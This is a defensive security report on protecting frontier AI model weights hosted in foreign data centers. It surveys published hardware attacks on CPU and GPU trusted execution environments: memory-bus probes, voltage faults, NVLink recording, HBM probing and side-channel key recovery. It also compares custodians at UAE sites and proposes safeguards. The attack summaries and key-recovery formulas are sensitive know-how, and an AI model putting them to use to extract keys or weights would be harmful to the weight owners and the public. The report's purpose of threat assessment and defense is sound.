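The report can also omit some of the software. When a virtual machine starts, the host gives it tables that describe the hardware and can contain small programs, which the guest's operating system runs. The forum post describes BadAML, an attack that uses these programs to read and write a CVM's private memory, and states that the security company Edgeless Systems reproduced it on AMD SEV-SNP. Intel's firmware can include the tables in the TDX fingerprints, but according to the post, Google publishes no signed reference values to compare them with.

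Asad, McClurg and Woodhead explain that AMD's threat model treats the cloud company as untrusted when it operates the hypervisor, but assumes that it will not physically attack the hardware it hosts. They regard TEE.fail, Battering RAM and BadRAM as confirming that vendors were right to exclude physical attacks. Their position is consistent for a customer who has good reason to trust the company's staff and buildings, but it gives the weight owner no evidence that this trust is justified. A signed statement of ownership of the kind Intel has proposed would not be independent evidence, because it would come from the operator itself.

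## GPU links, GPU memory and the chips themselves

Memory-bus probes and forged reports attack the CPU's side of the server, but a model's weights spend little time there. Once loaded, they stay on the GPUs while the model runs. An operator who can't get them from the CPU could try the PCIe connection, the NVLink wires between GPUs, the high-bandwidth memory (HBM) beside each GPU, or the inside of the chips. Nvidia protects some of these places much better than others.

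### PCIe never repeats a ciphertext

An attacker who records unencrypted PCIe traffic can steal a model. In *Hermes Attack* (2021), Zhu, Cheng and colleagues used a bus analyser to record the traffic between a computer and its GPU, then rebuilt the neural networks the GPU was running. The copies were as accurate as the originals. The team used consumer GPUs and small image classifiers, but a larger model would also have crossed PCIe in readable form.

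In confidential mode, the sender encrypts each 16-byte block of a message with AES-GCM:

C = P ⊕ E(IV ‖ i)

P, C and E mean the same as in the memory encryption formula, except that E now uses the session key. IV is the 96-bit initialization vector, and i counts the blocks within a message. Because the IV changes with every message, an eavesdropper can't build a dictionary as they can on the memory bus.

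This works only if the sender never reuses an IV under the same key. If an IV were reused, E would give the same output both times, and an eavesdropper could combine the two ciphertexts to cancel it and get P ⊕ P′, the difference between the two plaintexts. There are about 8 × 10<sup>28</sup> possible IVs, though the encryption standard lets a sender reserve part of the IV as a fixed label, which leaves fewer for counting messages. Nvidia (2024) warned in the release notes for the first general release on the H100 that running out of IVs would crash the application, which is safer than reusing one.

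The same notes listed key rotation, which replaces the session key while the system runs, as a missing feature. Without it, an attacker with physical access could keep collecting ciphertext under one key and try to break it. Nertney and Mandakolathur wrote in August 2025 that Nvidia's software replaces keys automatically. But Nvidia (2025) said in that month's release notes for *Trusted Computing Solutions* that rotation did not yet work on Blackwell or in Hopper's eight-GPU mode. This gap does not give an attacker a practical way to obtain the weights, because restarting the CVM creates new keys and breaking a 256-bit AES key from ciphertext is far beyond anyone's known abilities.

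The IV also protects against replay. If an attacker records message 41 and resends it when the receiver expects message 42, the receiver checks the tag against its own count and rejects the message. Gu and colleagues found that each channel keeps separate counts for the two directions, and that there are 32 keys for the H100's eight copy engines, which move data in and out of the GPU. An attacker therefore can't pass off traffic in one direction as traffic in the other.

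The operator also gains little from a PCIe probe, because the bounce buffers are in ordinary host memory, where the hypervisor can copy the same ciphertext. Early H100 systems moved about 4 gigabytes per second over this path, so a 500-gigabyte model would cross in roughly two minutes, and the host could record all of the ciphertext without anyone opening the case. Nvidia had to make the traffic safe against a hostile hypervisor, which also protects it against a probe.

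### What PCIe encryption leaves exposed

Gu and colleagues found that the contents of the commands that the driver sends to the GPU are encrypted, but the queue headers and a table of memory addresses are in plaintext. The number of elements in a command can reveal its type, and a hostile host can change the pointers so that commands repeat, go missing or run out of order. By timing 4,394 transfers, the team could also tell those of 4,096 bytes from those of 256 bytes or less. They reported these findings to Nvidia and recommended encrypting the headers. An observer could use these details to follow what the server is doing, but they don't include the values of the weights.

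The session keys are a better target. The driver in the CVM and the GPU's firmware derive them all from a shared secret, which they agree on through a Diffie-Hellman exchange. Each side combines its own secret number with a public value from the other. The driver does its half of this calculation on the CPU, where TEE.fail has already exposed a similar kind of key.

An operator who recovered the driver's secret number could decrypt a recording of the model's transfer and obtain the exact weights. Nobody has published such an attack. The number changes with each session, so the operator would have to capture it during a single exchange, but could restart the CVM to try again. The attack would also depend on how the driver's cryptographic code uses memory.

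### Encrypting the PCIe link in hardware

Bounce buffers are slow because software has to encrypt and copy everything. Two standards together replace them. Integrity and Data Encryption (IDE) encrypts traffic in the PCIe hardware at each end of the link. The TEE Device Interface Security Protocol (TDISP) governs how a CVM checks a device and accepts it into its trusted area. After that, the GPU can read and write the CVM's private memory directly, and a mark on each packet shows that it belongs to the trusted connection. Intel calls its version TDX Connect, and AMD calls its version SEV-TIO.

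The CPU and GPU must both support the scheme, and any PCIe switch between them must pass the encrypted traffic through. Support has come slowly. According to Gu and colleagues, Nvidia's version 590 driver still sent everything through bounce buffers on both Hopper and Blackwell. Linux first supported PCIe link encryption and device authentication in version 6.19, in February 2026.

With the new method, programmers no longer have to decide which data to encrypt before it leaves the CVM, which removes a source of mistakes. The method also requires the CVM to trust the GPU, because an accepted GPU can read the CVM's private memory. It does not protect the memory bus, where a probe captures the same repeating ciphertext however the data is later sent to the GPU.

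### NVLink, readable on Hopper

Eight-GPU Hopper servers connect their GPUs through four switch chips. In the ordinary confidential mode, Nvidia treats those switches and the NVLink wires as untrusted, so each CVM can have only one GPU. If 90 percent of an H100's 80 gigabytes of HBM is protected, the protected part can hold at most 144 billion 4-bit weights, so larger models need several GPUs. The limit is lower in practice because a running model also needs working memory.

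For them Nvidia offers Protected PCIe, which gives all eight GPUs to one CVM. The copy engines could encrypt the traffic between GPUs, but routing it through them would slow some workloads. Nvidia writes in its introduction to the mode that Protected PCIe therefore "adjusts the security model to trust NVLink data", which leaves the data on the wires in plaintext.

A customer asked on Nvidia's developer forum whether a physical attacker could read NVLink traffic. The reply, in *Security issues in Protected PCIe mode*, was that this is possible but that the attacker would face practical obstacles. NVLink is proprietary, so its analysers are probably harder to find than PCIe analysers. The attacker would probably have to modify the circuit board to insert one, and the modification might disturb the signals enough to slow the system or corrupt data, which the user could notice.

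These obstacles would stop a technician with an hour alone in the server room. They are much weaker against a company that owns the servers, because it can practise on a spare machine until the disturbance disappears. A state could also overcome the first obstacle by paying engineers to build an NVLink analyser, which they would need to do only once.

It may sound reassuring that NVLink mostly carries intermediate results, but these can reveal weights. Much of a neural network consists of multiplications by a weight matrix W, which turn an input vector x into an output vector y = Wx. If an eavesdropper sees enough inputs and their outputs, simple algebra gives the matrix:

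W = YX<sup>−1</sup>

The columns of X are the recorded inputs and the columns of Y are the matching outputs. For a layer with 8,192 input values, 8,192 independent inputs are enough, and a busy server would handle that many quickly.

Solving for the weights of a real model is harder than this. Real models have other operations between the multiplications, software splits matrices across GPUs so that some intermediate values never cross a wire, and rounding adds noise. Nobody has published a recovery of a large model's weights from NVLink traffic. Still, a weight owner should assume that the traffic reveals something about the weights as well as users' prompts and answers.

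The owner can at least find out which mode a server is in. All eight GPUs must run in the same mode, each mode has its own verification software, and in Protected PCIe the attestation also covers the switches, as Nvidia explained when it released the mode. A policy that refuses Protected PCIe closes the gap as long as the hardware reports its mode correctly, but on Hopper it limits each CVM to one GPU.

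### Encrypted NVLink on Blackwell and Rubin

Blackwell GPUs have dedicated hardware that encrypts NVLink traffic at close to full speed, according to the forum thread *How does Blackwell support high performace NVLink encryption?*. In August 2025, a CVM could still use only one GPU, according to the release notes, although the white paper by Nertney and Mandakolathur already described a protected eight-GPU mode for Blackwell. A user in the forum thread later confirmed that servers with eight B200 GPUs were running with full NVLink encryption on the 590 driver. Nvidia now lists the feature for up to eight GPUs on both the B200 and the B300.

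The limit of eight excludes the largest Blackwell systems, which join 72 GPUs in a rack. StorageReview describes the Vera Rubin NVL72, which Nvidia announced in January 2026, as the first rack-scale platform with confidential computing across the whole system, "with every bus encrypted in transit". Nvidia says the platform's chips are in full production.

For a weight owner, this is an improvement on Hopper, since a probe between two GPUs would no longer record plaintext. But encryption in transit may not be enough to protect the CPU's memory. TEE.fail worked on both Intel and AMD, which also encrypt their memory buses, because the same data gave the same ciphertext. Rubin racks use Nvidia's own Vera CPU instead of an Intel or AMD processor, so the weight owner has to ask Nvidia whether Vera's memory encryption produces different ciphertext on every write and whether it detects replay.

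### Plaintext weights in HBM

The weights are unencrypted in HBM while the GPU works, and Nvidia relies on two barriers to protect them there. The first is access control. Gu and colleagues scanned 16 megabytes of the H100's control registers from the host, four bytes at a time. In confidential mode, 99.78 percent of the reads returned zeros, and only 1,042 fields still returned a value. The team couldn't determine what all of those fields do and asked Nvidia why they remain open.

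The GPU hardware also lets data leave the protected part of memory only through engines that encrypt it. Once a compute engine has touched that memory, the GPU blocks it from accessing anything outside. Nvidia adapted this idea from an older feature for protecting films, which let a GPU decode and display a film but not copy the frames elsewhere. In confidential mode, Nvidia also disables JTAG, a standard port for debugging chips, and limits the server's remote-management chip to basic health data.

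None of these rules would stop someone from reading the memory's electrical signals directly. The second barrier, the package, protects against this. Nvidia places the HBM stacks and the GPU on a shared piece of silicon with microscopic wiring between them and seals them together, so there is no socket where an attacker could fit a small circuit to read the signals. The H100 uses five stacks with 1,024 data connections each, so the attacker would also face 5,120 data lines, compared with 64 on an ordinary DDR5 memory module.

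An attacker can't remove the memory and read it later, as in a cold boot attack on ordinary modules, because HBM loses its contents long before a stack could be taken out of the package. The attacker would instead have to open the package and attach probes while the GPU kept running. In their 2026 paper, Gu and colleagues call such attacks technically challenging, with a high chance of permanently damaging the silicon. Their 2025 paper calls them highly impractical and gives this as the reason Nvidia doesn't encrypt the memory.

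Nvidia does encrypt GPU memory that sits outside the GPU package. The RTX PRO 6000 Blackwell Server Edition uses separate memory chips on the circuit board, and Nvidia states in the August 2025 release notes that it encrypts the traffic to them. The notes contain no such statement for the B200, which uses HBM. Smaller models can run on the RTX PRO 6000 with their weights encrypted in GPU memory, but the largest models run on GPUs with HBM. The public statements about Rubin cover data moving between chips, not data stored in HBM.

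No published attack has read a model's weights by probing HBM. Gu and colleagues' 2026 review of attacks on GPU hardware includes leaks through electromagnetic signals and shared caches, failures to isolate users who share a GPU, and code injection, but no attack that involves opening the chip package. Most of the attacks it covers assume that the attacker can already run programs on the victim's GPU. University laboratories have little reason to destroy expensive GPUs, so the lack of a published attack is limited evidence about what a state with its own chip industry could do. Engineers in that industry open packages and probe live chips as part of ordinary fault-finding.

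### Probing the inside of a chip

Chip makers need tools to look inside their chips for defects, and attackers can use the same tools. An attacker can remove the packaging and grind down the silicon, then cut or connect individual wires with a focused beam of ions, or touch them with fine needles. An attacker can also shine an infrared laser through the back of the chip and detect how the reflection changes as the transistors switch.

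Tajik, Lohrke and colleagues (*On the Power of Optical Contactless Probing*, 2017) used the laser method to read data inside a working 28-nanometre programmable chip after the chip had decrypted it. Current GPUs and server processors pack transistors much more densely, so one spot of laser light covers many of them and their signals blur together.

For an attacker with such a laboratory, a GPU's permanent identity key may be a better target than the weights. The key is a single short number stored in one place, while a trillion weights are spread over several GPUs. An operator with the key could forge the GPU's attestation reports, which it could not do with the Intel keys from TEE.fail. The on-chip secrets behind Intel's and AMD's signing keys are similar targets. An operator could ruin many chips trying to extract one such secret and still profit.

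### Making a processor miscalculate

Fault injection is much cheaper. A processor works in steps set by its clock, and signals must settle before each step ends. If the supply voltage drops for a moment, the transistors slow down and some signals arrive too late, so the processor stores a wrong value. A strong electromagnetic pulse near the chip can have a similar effect. The attacker tries to time the error so that the processor skips a security check or gets a cryptographic calculation wrong.

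A single wrong result can reveal a key. RSA, a widely used signature method, relies on two secret primes, p and q, whose product N is public. To save time, programs often calculate a signature separately for each prime and combine the halves. If a fault spoils only the half for q, the faulty signature s′ is still correct with respect to p, and anyone can then compute

p = gcd(s′<sup>e</sup> − m, N)

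Here m is the signed value, e is a public number, and gcd is the greatest common divisor. Dividing N by p gives q, and with both primes the attacker can sign anything. Good cryptographic software therefore checks a signature before releasing it, though a second fault might disrupt the check.

The most serious result against AMD is *One Glitch to Rule Them All* (2021), in which Buhren, Jacob and colleagues ran their own code on the AMD Secure Processor by disturbing the server chip's voltage while the processor was starting up. The attack worked on all three generations that then supported encrypted virtual machines, Zen 1 to Zen 3. It let them install altered firmware that decrypted a virtual machine's memory, and extract keys for forging attestation reports. They also showed how to derive valid SEV-SNP keys for any firmware version, which defeats AMD's method of retiring old keys through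 updates.

The fault hits code that AMD builds permanently into the chip, so firmware updates can't replace that code. The 2021 experiments predate Zen 4 and Zen 5, so they can't show whether those generations resist the attack. Zen 3 still matters because Nvidia named it, under the code name Milan, among the processors it supports for Protected PCIe. AMD issues a separate certificate chain for each generation, so a weight owner can refuse to send keys to Zen 3 servers.

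The first attacks of this kind on Intel processors came from software. *Plundervolt* (Murdock, Oswald and colleagues, 2020) showed that a privileged program could lower the processor's voltage through a hidden setting and extract keys from SGX enclaves. Intel released updates that disabled the setting. *VoltPillager* (Chen, Vasilakis and colleagues, 2021) then showed that a small circuit board attached to the wires between the processor and its voltage regulator could achieve similar results despite the updates. Intel replied that opening the case and tampering with the hardware were outside SGX's threat model.

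An attacker doesn't always have to open the case. In *PMFault*, Chen and Oswald (2023) reached the voltage regulator of a Supermicro server through its remote-management chip, then used it to break SGX's protections and, in other tests, to destroy processors. The manufacturer can close that route with new management firmware, but the host operator controls the management chip and can attach its own wires to the regulator.

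These Intel experiments predate the wide availability of TDX and don't show that the same faults would work against a CVM on a current Xeon. Intel has also started to build defences into its chips. In 2022, it described a circuit in its 12th-generation PC platforms that detects the timing errors that faults cause, but this circuit guards the security engine in the PC's chipset, not the main cores of a server processor.

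Nvidia's data center GPUs start up through a similar chain of signature checks, which makes them a possible target for voltage attacks, though Gu and colleagues' review includes no such attack on these GPUs. A successful attack would have to defeat both the signature checks and attestation, because the GPU derives its attestation key partly from the fingerprints of its firmware.

### Measuring power and radio emissions

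A chip draws slightly more or less power depending on the data it handles, and the changing currents produce a weak electromagnetic field. An attacker who measures the power or the field many times can compare the measurements with predictions for each possible value of a secret and keep the value that fits best. The attacker doesn't have to alter the chip, and the victim sees nothing unusual.

In *PLATYPUS*, Lipp, Kogler and colleagues (2021) recovered keys from SGX without laboratory equipment by reading the power meter built into Intel's processors. Intel then made the meter less informative. As with *Plundervolt*, the fix blocked the software attack but not the physical one, because someone with physical access to the server can attach a better meter.

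In *BarraCUDA* (2025), Horváth, Chmielewski and colleagues recovered the weights of neural networks running on the GPUs of small Nvidia computers for robots and cameras by holding an electromagnetic probe close to them. The Jetson Nano, one of their targets, has 128 GPU cores, while an H100 has more than 14,000, whose signals overlap.

The number of weights is an even bigger obstacle. At one weight per millisecond, recovering a trillion weights would take about 32 years. Attacking several servers that run the same model would shorten the time, but a cryptographic key of a few hundred bits would still be far easier to recover with this method.

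The table sets out how far published work has taken each attack and what it would require.

| Attack | Published result | Equipment and skill | Possible gain for the host operator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recording PCIe traffic | Demonstrated on unencrypted consumer GPUs | Commercial bus analyser; experience with PCIe | Only ciphertext and metadata in confidential mode |
| Recovering PCIe session keys through the memory bus | None; TEE.fail took a similar kind of key from SGX | Under $1,000 of equipment; expert knowledge of the CPU and the driver | The exact weights |
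| Recording NVLink in Hopper's eight-GPU mode | None, though the data is plaintext | Custom analyser and a modified circuit board; a skilled hardware team | Intermediate results, and any weights that software copies between GPUs |
| Probing HBM | None | Chip-analysis laboratory, specialists and GPUs to sacrifice | The exact weights |
| Voltage faults on AMD's Secure Processor | Demonstrated on Zen 1 to Zen 3 | Cheap microcontroller; expert work to develop, much less to repeat | CVM memory and forged reports |
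| Voltage faults on Intel processors | Demonstrated on SGX, not on TDX | Cheap microcontroller; expert work to develop | Keys in use inside a TEE |
| Electromagnetic measurement of a GPU | Demonstrated on small GPUs for robots and cameras | Probe, oscilloscope and statistical analysis; specialist training | Weights in principle, far too slowly for a frontier model |

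## What the exclusions mean when a foreign host operator holds the servers

When Intel, AMD or Nvidia places a physical attack out of scope, the custodian has to prevent it. The custodian is the party with physical charge of the server, which for a hosted model is usually the host operator. A weight owner may choose confidential computing to avoid trusting the operator's administrators, but still has to trust the operator's guards and technicians and the security of its storeroom.

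The vendors haven't always asked for that trust. *AMD Memory Encryption* (Kaplan, Powell and Woller, 2021), an AMD paper on SEV, the predecessor of SEV-SNP, describes an attacker who "may also have physical access to the machine", including its memory chips. This doesn't fit Keysight's 2025 statement that these threat models had always excluded physical attacks. The paper credits AMD's memory encryption with strong protection against snooping on the memory interface, and suggests it for remote data centers with limited physical security. It also says that even a malicious administrator at a cloud data center could not get at the data in a hosted virtual machine. AMD was then offering encryption as a partial substitute for physical security, whereas its 2025 bulletins in effect make physical security a condition for the encryption to work.

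### What the weight owner relies on the custodian for

The custodian has to keep strangers out of the server room, employ technicians who won't tamper, and control repairs and spare parts. It also has to be answerable in court and must not want the weights itself. How far a weight owner can rely on this depends on who the custodian is.

If the host is a private company with no particular ties to its government, its locks and cameras stop burglars but not anyone acting on the company owner's orders. Secretly tapping servers would still be risky for the company, because its technicians might refuse to fit a probe or might talk about it afterwards, and it could lose other customers. Repairs are the weak spot, because the weight owner has only the company's own records of what went into a server and what came out. An interposer could even arrive already fitted to a spare part, without anybody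 at the site knowing.

The same arrangements give less protection when a government backs the operator or can compel it. Its agents can enter the site with the operator's consent, or under a legal order that also forbids the operator to tell its customer. If the state vets the technicians, it can choose people who will follow such orders. A weight owner can still sue, but the state may keep the evidence secret. The company also no longer decides alone whether to attack, and that decision could change with a new government or a war, years after the servers were installed.

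A US cloud company that runs servers in a local partner's building is subject to US law and would lose far more than it gained by stealing a customer's model. If its own staff do all the work on the servers, in a hall that only they can open, relying on the company is mostly reasonable. But the partner still owns the building, including its loading dock and power supply, and may employ the guards. The cloud company's local staff are also subject to local law. A lot depends on who enters the hall for emergency repairs, such as replacing a failed power supply at night.

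| Relied on for | Private foreign operator | State-linked operator | US cloud company in a partner's building |
|---|---|---|---|
| Restricted entry | Good against outsiders only | Good against outsiders, not against the state | Good if the cloud company alone controls the hall |
| Vetted technicians | Fair; staff may refuse or talk | Weak if the state does the vetting | Good for its own staff, unknown for the partner's |
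| Controlled repairs and parts | Weak; the operator keeps the records | Weak, and a state laboratory may be available | Good if parts never pass through the partner's hands |
| Legal liability | Fair, in a foreign court | Weak | Good for the cloud company, weak for the partner |
| No wish to attack | Usually good | Depends on the government | Good for the cloud company, uncertain for the partner |

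A server in Virginia also has a custodian, and the American government can pressure companies too, but an American lab already answers to that government.

### Who holds the servers at two Gulf sites

Several companies share Stargate UAE, the first phase of a planned 5-gigawatt campus in Abu Dhabi. According to an official statement in Gulf News' *Stargate UAE*, the Emirati AI company G42 builds the cluster and OpenAI and Oracle operate it. Sheikh Tahnoun bin Zayed al Nahyan, the country's national security adviser and a brother of its president, controls G42, according to The Straits Times' *UAE revises AI data center plan after Iranian attacks, sources say* (2026). In a November 2026 update, Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate UAE* lists G42 as the likely owner of the chips and OpenAI as their user, and projects that the first two buildings will reach 200 megawatts in December. If that is right,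 OpenAI and Oracle will run machines they don't own in buildings constructed by a company that the national security adviser controls.

The state also helps defend the site from outside attack. The campus is near Al Dhafra Air Base, which hosts American troops, and Iran's armed forces named the campus in April as a potential target. Sources told Reuters that the authorities were considering air defences and underground buildings, and would probably spread the later phases across the country, which would mean more guards and storerooms. Public accounts don't name the people who guard the doors or replace failed memory modules.

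Microsoft's case is closer to that of a US cloud company in a partner's building. Khazna, a G42 subsidiary, is to build and operate 200 megawatts of new capacity, according to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *Microsoft, G42 Announce Major UAE Data Centre Expansion*. A data center operator in this role usually runs the building, power and cooling, while the cloud company runs the servers. Khazna is 60 percent owned by G42 and 40 percent by e&, the state-owned telecoms company, according to *The United Arab Emirates’ AI Ambitions* from CSIS, a Washington think tank. Microsoft's chips in the country already support frontier models from OpenAI and Anthropic, according to TechRound's *microsoft g42 expand uae data centres*.

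The CSIS researchers toured a G42 data center in late 2024, where G42 and Microsoft representatives told them security matched typical American commercial standards. They found no evidence to dispute this. Microsoft writes that it had to meet strong cybersecurity and national security conditions to get its export licences. G42 promises physical access controls, staff screening and continuous monitoring in what it calls its Regulated Technology Environment. It also plans a system to verify the location and physical control of its American chips. By April 2026 the US State Department was describing the Regulated Technology Environment as operational, according to Bloomberg Government's *US, UAE to ‘Deepen’ AI Export Controls Talks After Joint Meeting* (2026).

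It is hard to tell from outside whether the security rules for G42's chips cover physical tampering. The US Commerce Department made chip exports to G42 conditional on "rigorous security and reporting requirements", and the Middle East Institute has urged the department to publish them. G42's announcement is about keeping chips in approved locations and in authorised use. Checking a server's location and counting its GPUs would not reveal a probe on its memory bus.

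The American rules on who may receive chips have loosened. In *Enhanced Favorable Treatment for the United Arab Emirates* (Federal Register, 2026), the Commerce Department gave licence-free access to Emirati government agencies, including the armed forces, and to G42, its subsidiary Core42 and a list of American companies. The approval for G42 and Core42 lapses on 6 April 2027 unless the department gives notice otherwise. They are supposed to become US companies by then or apply again. That change would give American courts more power over the company holding the servers, but not over the territory where the servers are.

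Stargate UAE is due to use Nvidia's GB300 systems, and Microsoft's latest licence covers the same line. These systems pair the GPUs with Nvidia's Grace processor, which has neither TDX nor SEV-SNP for the GPU protection to rely on. Each rack also connects more GPUs than Blackwell's encrypted links cover. A weight owner using these racks therefore depends on the custodian to prevent much more than the excluded physical attacks.

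G42 executives told the CSIS researchers that with software built on Microsoft's confidential computing, foreign governments can demand data held in the UAE but cannot read it. The exclusion of physical attacks matters less to Emirati customers here, because the servers are in their own country.

### Which excluded attacks become practical

The published attacks on the memory bus needed physical access to the hardware and control of the host's software, and a host operator already has both.

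The operator also has time to work out an attack on a spare server and then use it on every machine of the same type. An attack that ruins nine processors out of ten would probably fail for a thief with one server, but an operator with thousands of identical servers can still use it if it accepts the expense.

A running CVM loses its keys when the power goes off, so the operator can't move a server to a laboratory with the model still loaded. It has to restart the CVM there and ask the weight owner for the model key. The weight owner may not be able to tell that the server has moved, because the operator can route the request through the data center's network and an attestation report doesn't give the server's location.

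The table rates how much each of these advantages matters to each attack. "Essential" means the attack probably fails without the advantage, "helps" means the advantage makes the attack quicker or safer, and "minor" means the advantage makes little difference.

| Attack | Unlimited time | Many identical machines | Control of host software | Removal to a laboratory | State funding | Practical for the host operator? |
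|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reading secret keys from the memory bus | Helps | Helps | Essential | Helps | Minor | Yes |
| Redirecting memory addresses on AMD servers with DDR4 | Helps | Helps | Essential | Helps | Minor | Yes |
| Altering or replaying memory on DDR5 | Essential | Helps | Essential | Helps | Helps | Plausible after a development effort |
| Voltage faults on AMD's Secure Processor | Helps | Helps | Helps | Helps | Minor | Yes on Zen 1 to Zen 3, unknown on later chips |
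| Recording NVLink in Hopper's eight-GPU mode | Essential | Essential | Helps | Essential | Helps | Recording is plausible; nobody has turned it into weights |
| Taking signing secrets from inside a chip | Essential | Essential | Minor | Essential | Essential | Only with a chip-analysis laboratory |
| Probing weights in high-bandwidth memory | Essential | Essential | Helps | Essential | Essential | Uncertain even then |
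| Measuring power use or radio emissions | Helps | Helps | Helps | Helps | Minor | For keys perhaps, not for a frontier model's weights |

State funding is decisive only for the two attacks that go inside the chip package. A private company with a few good engineers could read a key from the bus, the attack that leads most directly to a model. Unlike a hobbyist, that company has access to the server room and control of the host's kernel. A lab in a foreign data center therefore can't take much comfort from the operator's lack of government ties, except as evidence about its motives.

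If the cloud company or the lab runs all the host software, as OpenAI and Oracle might at Stargate UAE, the building's owner does not control the host at first. It gains that control once it has the machine on a workbench and can boot it with any software it likes.

### A server goes away for repair

Suppose an AI lab runs a model on a hundred servers in a foreign operator's data center, each with Intel processors, TDX in cryptographic mode and eight Nvidia GPUs. The lab has encrypted the weights with one model key, and its release service sends that key to any CVM that passes attestation. Server 37 drops off the network. The operator writes that a memory module has failed and that the machine is going to a workshop. Nine days later, server 37 reconnects and requests the model key.

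Nobody could have read the weights from the server while it sat unpowered in the workshop. The CVM's keys and the contents of the GPUs' memory disappeared when the server lost power, and the disk holds only ciphertext. The lab still has to worry about what people in the workshop learned from the server or added to it.

It has lost four assurances:

- **The signing key is secret.** The workshop could have run the server for nine days with its own software and a probe on the bus, and extracted the key that certifies its attestation reports. The operator could then ask for the model key from any computer, in server 37's name.
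- **The memory bus is clean.** An interposer may now sit under the new module. It could pick up the private key that the CVM uses to receive the model key.
- **The other parts are original.** Somebody may have attached wires to the processor's voltage regulator, or replaced the board.
- **The server is in the data center.** The machine that answers may still be on the workshop bench.

The lab has limited ways to detect tampering. It knows about the nine-day gap and the restart. If the workshop swapped the processor or a GPU, the lab could notice the new part's different identity, provided it kept a record of the old ones and the report is genuine. A speed test inside the CVM might show slower memory, since the WireTap team had to slow the memory down to record it, but a replacement module of another make could have the same effect. Server 37's attestation report would look the same with or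 without a probe on the bus.

Keysight points out that every platform has its own signing key, so a leaked key compromises only that processor's identity. But all hundred servers receive the same model key, so the operator needs to get it from only one of them.

The lab could not detect an attack from the number of repairs if the operator waited for a genuine fault and used that machine. Suppose the lab had 10,000 servers and 2 percent of them went to a workshop each year. About four a week would come back, nearly all of them honestly repaired. The number of repairs would look unusual only if the operator attacked too many machines or was careless.

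Emergencies create the same doubt on a larger scale. The Straits Times reports that attacks in March 2026 damaged two Amazon data centers in the UAE and one in Bahrain. After a strike like that, a lab would struggle to tell whether a missing server had burned or someone had taken it.

The safe decision is never to send server 37 a key again. The lab loses one server that way, but it would have to make the same decision after every repair, including the many in which only a memory module had failed.

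### How security frameworks rate state attackers

Several later frameworks use the scale from RAND's 2024 report on securing model weights, which sorts attackers into five classes and defines a security level that should probably stop each one. The fourth class covers standard operations by the leading cyber powers, which RAND described as roughly 100 specialists working for a year with up to $10 million. The fifth covers those powers' highest-priority operations, with about 1,000 people, several years and up to $1 billion. RAND did not think labs could yet hold off the fifth class, and expected them to need help from national security agencies.

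A host operator is hard to place on this scale. Attackers in RAND's classes spend much of their money and time gaining access, which the host already has. An academic team did its part of the work on TEE.fail with less than $1,000 of equipment, which by budget alone would put it near the bottom. A modest team that also controls the server room and the kernel can arguably do what would take an attacker in one of the top two classes to do from outside. An operator that can also call on its government's intelligence service may belong in those classes anyway.

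AI companies have since addressed state attackers in their own security rules, sometimes by excluding them. When Anthropic activated its ASL-3 security standard for more dangerous models in May 2025, it excluded sophisticated insiders and state programmes that specifically target the company. That year Google DeepMind tied its recommendations to RAND's security levels and went up to the fourth of five. A lab that doesn't promise to keep a determined state out of its own offices can hardly promise to do so in a building that somebody else owns.

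The hosts use other standards. G42 cites the principles of NIST SP 800-53, the US government's general catalogue of security controls, which doesn't grade attackers. The CSIS researchers doubted whether commercial-grade controls would be enough against state thieves, in the United States as much as in the UAE. RAND wrote mainly for labs that guard their own weights, and export officials worry mainly about smuggled chips. Neither approach produces a rating of how well a site would withstand its own operator, which a weight owner would need here.

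### Reasons to think the risk is smaller

A host operator caught stealing a model could expect to lose its customers and its supply of American chips. This would put a large investment at risk. Epoch AI, for example, projects a capital cost of $37.9 billion for Stargate UAE by 2028. If the operator is purely commercial, the threat of these losses is probably the strongest protection a weight owner has.

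But the threat deters only in proportion to the chance of discovery, and a host with a passive probe may consider that chance small. If an operator had the full $37.9 billion at stake and put the chance at 1 percent, its expected loss would be $379 million, and even that is too high because the operator would keep the buildings. A government might well pay as much for the weights of a leading model. A technician paid by a third country, which has no stake in the contract, might also fit the probe.

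An attacker could steal the weights more easily without opening a server, by bribing a lab employee, stealing a password or exploiting a bug in the software that serves the model. Most thieves will try these methods first, so a lab with poor security of its own shouldn't focus on defending against interposers. A lab can fix its own software and watch its own staff, but it has no such control over the host's site, so physical attacks there become more attractive as the lab's own security improves. The host itself may already prefer a physical attack, because breaking into the lab's network could leave evidence there, while a probe stays on the host's premises.

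Confidential computing still gives some protection when a foreign host holds the servers. Rob Stubbs, a reader of Schneier's post, objected that TEEs still shield data from malicious code on the same machine and let a customer check what is running, and that stopping every physical threat would require the tamper-resistant casings of specialised security hardware. He is right. Without confidential computing, one disgruntled administrator could secretly copy the weights in an afternoon, whereas stealing them from a protected server takes hardware skills, taking the server out of service and probably a few colleagues, any of whom might talk. A lab should want this protection wherever its servers are, but it is a poor argument for sending the weights to a particular country, because a determined operator can assemble those few people.

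The published attacks also took keys, and nobody has shown the theft of a frontier model's weights with any of them. But a host operator that already stores the encrypted weights needs only the model key to read them. WireTap used a forged report to get a secret from a blockchain's test network. A lab's release service might have checks that the test network lacked, and nobody has tested this in public. University researchers have no frontier model to test these attacks on, and an intelligence service that had succeeded would have no reason to publish.

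## Safeguards that could cover the excluded attacks

Someone has to install an interposer, either a technician in the server room or a worker who handled the memory module before it arrived. The vendors don't defend against that person, so the owner of the weights has to. The most direct way is to station its own staff with the machines.

### Staff, cameras and retired processors

A lab could rent a locked hall inside the operator's data center and staff it with its own employees or those of a firm both sides accept. The operator's technicians would still replace failed parts, but only with one of these staff present. This would cover nearly every excluded attack, including putting probes on the memory bus, attaching wires to a voltage regulator and secretly moving a server to a workshop.

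Large cloud companies already guard their own sites in a similar way. The forum post *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs* lists armed guards, biometric checks and six layers of access control at Google's data centers. According to the post, only such guarding stops someone with $1,000 of equipment in a briefcase from getting the attestation keys. The TEE.fail attack could be carried out during a guard's lunch break.

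Keeping two people on duty around the clock takes 336 staff hours a week, or nine employees on 40-hour weeks, and ten or eleven once they take holidays. At an assumed $200,000 per employee, staffing one hall would cost about $2 million a year. A large campus would need many such teams, but even 20 would be cheap compared with the projected cost of Stargate UAE. Getting permission is harder, because the operator has to accept foreign staff who can turn its technicians away, and the host government has to give the staff visas.

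The lab's staff also have to watch what enters and leaves the hall. An interposer like those in the published attacks sits between a memory module and its slot, so the module stands visibly higher than the ones beside it. Finding a circuit built into the module itself would require comparing X-ray images of the module with images of a known good one. Staff can also compare the size a module reports with the size on its label, which would catch the false size record that BadRAM used.

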